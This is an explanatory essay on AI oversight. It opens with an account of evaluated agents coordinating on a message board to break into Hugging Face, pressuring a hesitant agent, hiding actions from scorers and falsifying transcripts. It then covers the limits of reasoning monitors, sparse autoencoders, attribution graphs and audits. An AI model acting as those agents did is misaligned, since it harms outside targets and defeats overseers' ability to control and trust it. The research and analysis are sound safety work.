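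The agents influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent paused because it recognised the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

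This would be hard to predict by testing agents one at a time. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would find a way to leave messages for others. A tester who ran 1,000 isolated agents would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Among 20,000 agents running together, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others then only have to notice the messages. The first success changes the inputs of all the other agents, so the tester can't treat their failures as independent.

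Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR lists two main sources of data: the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw written reasoning. Neither source consists of activations. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI describes its own review of the models' behaviour as covering written reasoning, actions and final outputs.

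In this case the text was very informative, because many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since OpenAI improved them with hindsight, but it was running no such monitors on these evaluations. People had also seen earlier signs. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. After an alert in June, the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

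The incident therefore supports the sceptics' priorities, because ordinary monitoring and a quicker response would probably have prevented it without anyone examining the model's activations. But the incident is poor evidence that assurance is available outside the model. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, and the agents got past them through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

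### What internal evidence could still add

Copies of the models produced every message and command in the break-in, so each step had underlying activations. The weights had probably already changed in relevant ways. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. It believes this behaviour grew out of training in legitimate teamwork. Inspectors could in principle have looked for such a tendency, but they could not have predicted from it that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face.

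Internal evidence might also help explain what the transcripts leave unclear. METR isn't sure why agents that wanted to hide their actions from the scorer showed no interest in hiding their written reasoning. Training may have made them unconcerned about scorers reading it, or they may have picked up the idea from a paper about the evaluation. Researchers with access to the model could look for a representation of the scorer, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

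Investigators could also use activations to check the written record. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR can't rule out subtler changes. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and isn't confident that it would have noticed if those copies had lied. Stored activations would be another source of evidence, as long as the agents couldn't alter them.

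*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* examines whether a model's text and actions can look fine while evidence of a problem remains inside it. The break-in wasn't such a case, since anyone who read the transcripts could see the evidence. Hidden problems of this kind should become more likely as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, something Anthropic has already observed in Claude Mythos 5.2.

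A full investigation would also have to examine where the behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. METR's investigation didn't cover these questions. Internal evidence seems most likely to help answer them, because the answers depend on how training changed the weights.

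## How much of a model current tools explain

Current tools explain only part of how a large model works, so the evidence they provide from its internals is incomplete. ARC could account for every failure of a ten-parameter model in AlgZoo, but nobody has come close to that with a large language model. People who hope for full understanding see the unexplained part as work still to do, while doubters suspect it may contain the worst failures. Who is right depends on how large that part is and what it contains.

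### The error term

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation x into a part that people can try to label and a part that they can't:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features don't capture. The network then computes with all of x, including the error. Researchers usually report the error's size as the share of the activations' variance that the features don't explain.

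A small unexplained share can still contain something important. Suppose activations average zero, a typical one has length 10, and the features reproduce it with an error of length 3, so the unexplained share is 3²/10² = 9%. If a medical chatbot represents "this weight is in pounds" with a vector of length 1, that vector accounts for 1% of the squared length, so all of it could be in the error. The error might also contain features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, information that the network doesn't store as directions, or harmless noise.

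Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the error should contain that feature's direction whenever the activation does, and a linear formula should predict that part of the error from the activation. They fitted such formulas to dictionaries for three language models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. The formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary.

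The part of the error that the formulas couldn't predict is harder to remove with larger dictionaries. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, with the number of features active at once held fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. Engels and colleagues then trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were harder to label. Putting the unpredictable part back into the model improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it wasn't just noise.

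Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same word-pieces as small ones. A developer who inspected a model with a small dictionary and then with a large one would therefore tend to miss the same things both times.

### Explained variance and missing features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is impossible to count how many a sparse autoencoder has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and the most common could appear about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They trained four leading types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with room for exactly 3,200 features.

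All four dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. A few common features account for most of the variance, so a dictionary can explain much of it without learning the rest.

If dictionaries for language models behave in the same way, a list of features made for enumerative safety would omit most features, and testing would also be least likely to reach the omitted ones. Real features may be easier to find than artificial ones that point in random directions. But Korznikov and colleagues found another reason to distrust explained variance on a real model's activations, where dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for dictionaries that could learn freely. *Takeaways From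 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its performance on tasks people care about.

### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on one such task, telling from a model's activations whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from other collections and included kinds of disguise that the training prompts lacked. This test disproved the Nanda team's expectation that probes made from a few dictionary features would learn fewer accidental patterns.

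An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0, a perfect ranking, on the familiar prompts and more than 0.99 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single dictionary feature couldn't separate even the training prompts well. Probes that combined several features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

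To isolate the effect of the error term, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the dictionary's version of each activation, which is x without ε. Leaving out ε lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The error therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who had checked the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it lost almost none of this information.

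Smith and colleagues caution that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to express it. The dictionary also revealed an unexpected flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probes as well.

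Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that combining dictionary features with simpler methods did not consistently beat the simpler methods alone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on raw activations were better than dictionary features at detecting whether a question was answerable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most such tests use clean labels and data that change little between training and testing, which may make dictionaries look less useful than they are. That objection is weaker against DeepMind's test, where the dictionaries did worst on the data that had changed. A better defence is that these tests use known problems, so they are weak evidence of how well a dictionary would reveal an unknown one.

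The error can at least serve as a warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a system that uses a dictionary to steer an image model, but only on images that the dictionary reconstructs well. When the dictionary fit the data poorly, the system mostly didn't steer the model and avoided most of the harm. A developer could similarly flag inputs with unusually large errors for review. This would catch some unfamiliar inputs, but not a case like the arrow for pounds, where the missing part is small and the error looks normal.

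### How an attribution graph is built

A dictionary lists what a model represents at one point in its computation. An attribution graph is an attempt to trace how those representations lead to an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

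The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's neuron layers using features that are mostly inactive. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, they replace the neuron layers with this imitation and add an "error node" wherever its output differs from the original. They leave unchanged the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position in the text takes from earlier ones. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output by multiplying the feature's strength by the weight of the connection.

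The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the real model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step, which the answer "Austin" alone could not show.

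### What the graphs leave out

In the version for Haiku, the imitation's average error was 21.7%. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a researcher who traces a behaviour back to one can't trace it any further. Haiku refused one request with garbled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had led to the refusal. As in DeepMind's test, the tool did worst on unusual input.

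The method also takes the attention patterns as given. On a three-option question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer, B, to a feature active on the text after "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

A third gap is that the graph includes only active features unless someone adds others. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

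Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough and depends on what the researchers found satisfying. If a graph would reveal a dangerous mechanism only a quarter of the time, then finding nothing in the graph would lower a 10% suspicion that the mechanism exists only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update", and that the gaps were still unacceptably large for guaranteeing that powerful models are safe.

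The time needed to read the graphs is another limit. Each graph explains the choice of a single word-piece, and a trained reader usually needs one or two hours to understand it in outline. At that rate, tracing every piece of a 500-piece answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. AI systems could presumably do much of this reading, but the graphs would still have the same gaps.

The explained share may also be too high. In a toy model whose workings were known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that this kind of imitation can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produces the same behaviour. A graph built on it would have little error but still describe the wrong computation.

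### Why a good average doesn't rule out rare failures

Most of these scores are averages. Researchers often replace part of a model with an explanation and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text, usually in nats. The loss on a word-piece is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. An explanation that is wrong by 10 nats on one word-piece therefore gives a probability that is too high or too low by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

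Suppose an explanation is perfect except on one word-piece in ten million, where it is wrong by 10 nats. Its average error is only a millionth of a nat. If the model produces a billion word-pieces a day, the explanation would still be wrong on about 100 of them, and any of those could be where a medical chatbot writes the wrong dose.

The average gap between model and explanation also limits how common large gaps can be. If the average size of the gap is g nats, then the gap can be 10 nats or more on at most a fraction g/10 of the word-pieces, because otherwise those pieces alone would push the average above g.

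| Average gap (nats) | Largest possible share with a gap of 10 nats or more | Cases per billion word-pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The average gap does set a limit, but for that limit to be useful, the gap would have to be far smaller than anyone could measure by sampling. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) show that sampling can establish an upper bound on a language model's average loss. They run the model on a dictionary's version of its activations, then add up the loss of that version, the average gap between it and the original, a penalty for inputs that need features outside a set chosen beforehand, and an allowance for sampling error.

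With a million test sequences and 95% confidence, the allowance in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's formula is about 0.44% of the range of possible losses. If that range is 10 nats, the allowance is 0.044 nats, or 44,000 times the shift that the rare error causes. They count a bound as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing every word-piece with equal probability, and they obtained such bounds for three models. This is a reasonable test of whether a dictionary keeps most of what a model needs to predict text, but it can't detect a failure on one word-piece in ten million.

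Looking for the largest gap in the sample works better than averaging, because a single error of 10 nats stands out. But by the rule of three, a tester would need about 30 million independently drawn word-pieces for a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

### Running only the part that people understand

A commenter on Nanda's May 2025 essay suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% where a mechanism for deception might be, and they wouldn't have to show that this remainder was harmless. Ideally, the understood part would still be capable enough to do research or supervise other models.

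Another commenter agreed in principle but replied that published explanations account for more like 20–50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. The commenter cited an earlier discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, in which Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt debated the field's progress with Nanda in 2023. It measures the share explained by comparing three losses:

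share explained = (L_average − L_explanation) / (L_average − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss. L_average is the loss when researchers freeze a component at its average output, and L_explanation is the loss when they replace the component with what their explanation predicts. If these losses are 3, 5 and 4 nats, the explanation accounts for half of what the component does.

On this measure, the participants gave a score of about 10–20% to the explanation that certain attention heads simply continue repeated patterns. Nanda's best example was a head in the small model GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. A loose description of the head recovered 77% of its effect, and a more specific one recovered 30–40%.

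Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a whole model would need to recover about 99% of its performance. He roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 was already about 98% of the way from simple word statistics to GPT-4's performance. An explanation of GPT-4 that recovered 98% might therefore cover only what GPT-3.5 could do and miss all the abilities that made GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda found this compelling but thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places rather than from slight improvements everywhere. If so, an explanation with a lower score could still be useful if it covered those places, and one with a very high score could miss them. For enumerative safety, Nanda thought something like 99.9% would be necessary.

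Ameisen and colleagues tried a version of the commenter's proposal. They ran an 18-layer model with its neuron layers replaced by the transcoder and no error nodes to correct it. On prompts where the original model had been right but not very confident, the replacement predicted the same next word-piece half the time. It also kept the original attention layers, which the transcoder doesn't explain, so a large part of it remained unexplained. Weight-sparse transformers wouldn't need a replacement, but they would take much more computing power.

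Nanda's own reply concerned the word "understand". A dictionary's reconstruction of an activation may carry information that its labels don't mention, because the network can use the exact strength of each feature, while a label usually gives only its topic. For example, a feature labelled "body weight" might be slightly stronger when the weight is in pounds. The transcoder for Haiku uses 235 features per word-piece on average. If later layers can distinguish 256 levels of strength in each feature, which is 8 bits, the strengths could carry up to 235 × 8 = 1,880 bits per word-piece. Someone who ran only the labelled features and discarded the error would still be keeping all of that unexplained information.

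Nanda allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but still worried about what could emerge when a very large number of rules of thumb combine, even if each makes sense by itself. Nanda also estimated a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligence could hide something harmful in a system that people thought they understood. The commenter's proposal could therefore provide a guarantee only if people knew what every strength encodes and how the features act together, and they couldn't establish either from a score of 99.9% on predicting text.

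## Whether a correct explanation can be told from a plausible one

An explanation can account for everything people have seen a network do and still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, and has to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It might compute |a − b|, or it might compute a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1). Both formulas give the right output when the inputs are zeros and ones. But if a fault elsewhere sets both inputs to 0.5, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. Someone who had settled on the wrong formula would then predict the wrong output, even if they had tested it on every combination of zeros and ones.

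### Two accounts of the same networks

One such disagreement was about very small networks trained to combine shuffles of five cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The networks received two shuffles and had to name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and the trained networks get almost all of them right.

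Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each of the two shuffles into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer. Adding 5 hours and 9 hours on a clock face is a simpler example. Starting from 12, turning the hand by 150 degrees and then by 270 leaves it pointing at 2. Each hour's score is twice the cosine of the angle between it and the hand, which gives 2 for 2 o'clock, about 1.73 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and less for the rest. Shuffles need bigger matrices than these rotations do, but a similar score is highest for the right answer.

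The evidence for this explanation looked good. Two scores of this kind explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's outputs, and the network's loss fell by 70% when the researchers kept only the part of the outputs that these scores explained. The researchers also reported finding the matrices for the two shuffles, and for their product, inside the network.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded instead that each neuron checks something simpler, such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron adds two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle sends card 1, and the other on which position the second shuffle moves to position 5. For example, if the first shuffle sends card 1 to position 2, it might contribute 2, and a second shuffle that moves position 2 to position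 5 would contribute −2. The sum is zero only when card 1 ends up in position 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and position, are enough to identify the whole shuffle. The shuffles that send card 1 to position 5 form a coset, so this explanation became known as the coset account.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by changing the networks. A neuron of this type outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, so it can't distinguish a negative sum from a true zero. If the coset account is right, the networks should do better when each neuron passes on the size of its sum and ignores the sign. With this change, the average loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. The researchers saw no reason to expect this improvement if the matrix account were right. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset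 account equally well, because a network that counts the cosets shared by the true answer and each candidate would produce similar scores.

### A test that counts what an explanation leaves out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The matrix account left out how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account gave the condition under which a neuron's two numbers should cancel, but many choices of numbers meet that condition and still make a bad network.

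The new account starts from small sets of vectors. Applying any shuffle to one of these sets only rearranges its vectors. The main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, with at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. If the set of pairs is complete, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, not on which question the network received. A network that fits this description perfectly and gets one question right must therefore get all 14,400 right.

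To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs like those Gross and colleagues had written for the task of picking the largest number. A program builds an idealised network that fits the explanation perfectly and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then calculates how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 10 points and could shrink by at most 6, the real network must be right. If it could shrink by 12, the program hasn't proved that the network answers that question correctly.

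The coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% on any of the 100 networks. The new account guaranteed an average of 50.4%, with close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Computing the new guarantee took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every question. The researchers learned from the failed proofs that they did not yet understand those networks. In many of them, they found specific differences from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors.

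A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may do it badly. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a good bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a bad one as only weak evidence against it. They found that experiments like those of Stander and colleagues can support a wrong explanation. When they made the same changes to a network that the coset account cannot describe, the results still supported the account.

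Both earlier teams studied small networks on well-understood tasks, could check every possible input, and had a large body of mathematics to draw on. Stander and colleagues noted that people who study real models have none of these advantages. If careful researchers can confidently give an incomplete explanation under these conditions, a convincing account of a mechanism in a language model deserves much less trust.

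Another way to settle such a dispute is to prove what training produces. A theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) shows that, for certain groups in which the order of the operations doesn't matter, very wide networks end up taking a majority vote among their neurons, whose individual errors cancel. That leaves much less room for rival explanations, but the theorem doesn't cover card shuffles, where order does matter.

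### Counting the explanations that fit

The shuffling networks had three published explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count all the explanations that fit a much smaller network. This network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to detect when exactly one input is 1.

The researchers first listed every circuit in the network, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each one by itself. Eighty-five did the task perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

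The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task. They searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Each match is a possible explanation of the network, but most are incompatible with one another because they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

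Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. This might help with language models, which perform many tasks. But in a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

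These counts make the problem look worse than it would be for a careful investigator. The task has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so almost any reasonable explanation can fit them. And the full network may not rely on a circuit that can do the task by itself. But researchers commonly use both of these criteria to judge explanations of much larger models, and Méloux and colleagues showed that an explanation can score perfectly on either and still have thousands of competing explanations.

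### Dictionaries that disagree

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can build the same tool twice and check whether the results agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. A program then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the matched features were as similar as possible overall. The researchers counted a feature as shared if its direction was close to its partner's in both the encoder, which reads activations, and the decoder, which rebuilds them.

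For a small model with 160 million weights, two dictionaries of 32,768 features each shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on the small model, on average about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the features that only one dictionary found were more than noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest match the program found in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A developer who trained only that other dictionary would have had no sign that the citation feature existed.

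Some dictionaries agree more than this. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older design was more stable than the newer one that gave these figures. Earlier studies found more than 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries for GPT-2. But the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, which is a bad sign for listing all the features of a large model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle: "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

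Two different dictionaries can both be useful, just as one map can divide a city by postcode and another by school district. Paulo and Belrose also conclude this, and recommend treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up activations. Enumerative safety requires more than a useful division, because it depends on a list of everything the model uses.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a dictionary that learns by rebuilding activations can't reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. For example, if every patient in the training text who gives a weight in pounds is American, a dictionary can use one feature for both facts and rebuild every activation as well as with two. The label "American patient" would fit all of the data but would mislead people about a British patient who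 used pounds.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs seems a stricter test than rebuilding them, because it shows whether a supposed mechanism affects the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the result depends heavily on how researchers choose what to swap.

One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then choose the other one. To test whether a model does this, researchers take the part of its activations that supposedly holds this record, replace it with the same part from another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The record may be spread over many neurons, so they first train an alignment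 map, a reversible translation of the activations into numbers that they can swap separately. Most researchers allow the map only to rotate the activation space.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that does the task if the map can be any reversible function. The most important assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart. A complicated enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network produce that output.

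The researchers also ran the test on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and the match was still 100%. In these cases the map had learned the algorithm from its own training, and the model had supplied only a record of its input.

The perfect scores came from new sentences that used familiar names. The score was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Testing an explanation on a different kind of data can therefore expose this sort of false match. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar gap, in which simplified versions of a model matched the original on familiar data but diverged from it on other data. But this check covers only the kinds of data that someone thinks to try, and an unknown failure may appear only on a kind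 that nobody has tried.

Researchers can also restrict which maps they allow between a network and an algorithm. Maps limited to rotations came close to a perfect match only after a model had learned the task, as they should in a sound test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow. It reports no known case in which a large language model stores a variable in a way that linear maps cannot reach. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite what they consider strong evidence that some neural networks store concepts in nonlinear ways. If they are right, researchers who allow only rotations will miss some real mechanisms, but allowing every map would lead them to find mechanisms that don't exist.

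Even linear maps can mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that maps only slightly more flexible than rotations can combine unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were too limited to find meaningful variables in the harder tasks, so researchers can't solve the problem by always using the simplest map.

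### Explanations written in English

A plausible explanation is especially tempting to accept when it is written as text. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model, which Anthropic calls the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the two copies only for rebuilding the activation accurately.

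A false statement therefore earns a reward whenever it helps the reconstructor produce the right numbers. Suppose a medical chatbot reads a message in American spelling about a child's medicine. From the description "a parent asking about a dose for a child", the reconstructor might produce an activation with a similarity of 0.90 to the original. If the verbalizer adds that the parent gave the child's weight in pounds, the similarity might rise to 0.92, because the reconstructor has learned to associate pounds with American spelling. Training would favour the longer description even if the parent never mentioned a weight. Training would also give little reward for a true statement about something that barely affects the activation.

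Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than an invented detail like the white jacket. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across explanations instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by independent methods. Looking for recurring themes should remove random inventions, but not mistakes that the verbalizer makes consistently.

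The best evidence for some of these explanations comes from outside the autoencoder. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, for example, the explanations only suggested where to look, and the malformed training data provided the evidence. A developer trying to rule out unknown faults would often have no such evidence to look for, because explanations that reveal no fault don't suggest where to look.

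### How to test an explanation

Interventions remain the usual defence against false explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of interventions partly to help researchers avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internals. An intervention is most informative when rival explanations predict different results, and when researchers choose both the change and the prediction before seeing the result. Sutter's random networks passed because the map could be adjusted to fit the test. But even well-chosen interventions rule out explanations better than they confirm them, as the experiments on the shuffling networks showed.

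Completeness tests require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that any component they exclude makes no causal difference. That would rule out many of the 85 circuits if the full network also used neurons outside them. The proofs for the shuffling networks are the strictest tests of this kind, because every unexplained part lowers the bound.

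Proofs also make it less important to find the correct explanation. Wu and colleagues designed their program so that a wrong explanation can make its bound useless but not false. If two incompatible explanations both led to a valid proof that a chatbot never gives a dangerous dose, patients would be safe from that error whichever explanation was correct. Rival explanations therefore don't prevent a guarantee about outputs, provided that somebody can complete a proof. They are still a serious obstacle to any claim that rests on an explanation alone, and to the claim that a tool explains why each failure occurs. Nobody has such a proof for language models, so people have to rely on weaker tests.

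Agreement between independent methods can help distinguish a correct explanation from a plausible one. Suppose that two methods each find the correct explanation 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong ones at random. When they agree, the explanation is right about 96% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 60%. Two dictionaries trained on the same text by the same procedure are closer to this second case, so the features they share could reflect the procedure more than the model. A text explanation and a change in the training data are much less likely to be wrong in the same way.

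Some disagreements may not need settling, because several explanations can be true at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that earlier accounts of how networks add on a clock face are all versions of one abstract algorithm, if we ignore how each kind of network carries it out. The dispute over card shuffles ended similarly, with a more complete account that included both sets of correct observations. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations can coexist in this way, and that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique one. But they fixed the behaviour to explain and the level of detail in advance, so most of their thousands of explanations do conflict.

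The choice of level matters most when a network makes mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* considers a network that follows a simple algorithm almost perfectly but treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this error. The simple algorithm may still be the better explanation in some ways, since it lets people say that the network has misrepresented those objects. A developer looking for failures needs both descriptions, because the simple one shows what the network should have done but predicts the right answer for the pair that the network gets wrong.

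## Whether auditors find faults they were not told about

An explanation can be useful in an audit even if it is wrong, because an auditor can treat it as a lead, check it against the model's behaviour or training data, and drop it if nothing turns up. The important measure is therefore how often auditors find a fault they weren't told about. Most experiments on this question use faults that researchers plant and keep secret from the auditors.

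### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

The early experiments used image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to take shortcuts. One network estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers had put a hospital's tag on every training image from the youngest group, so the network could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as faulty only if adding the cue to ordinary images switched its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

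Besides saliency maps, the researchers tested concept scores, which show how much the network relies on a concept the user names, and influence rankings, which list the training images that most affected an answer. When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, the saliency maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. When they had only images without the cue, none of the three methods reliably exposed the faulty networks. The saliency maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that didn't use it.

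Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the faulty classifier got a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people less confident but not enough to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those given concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. A concept score requires someone to name the concept first, so it is the least suited of the three kinds of explanation to a fault that nobody suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, using a different way of comparing the methods.

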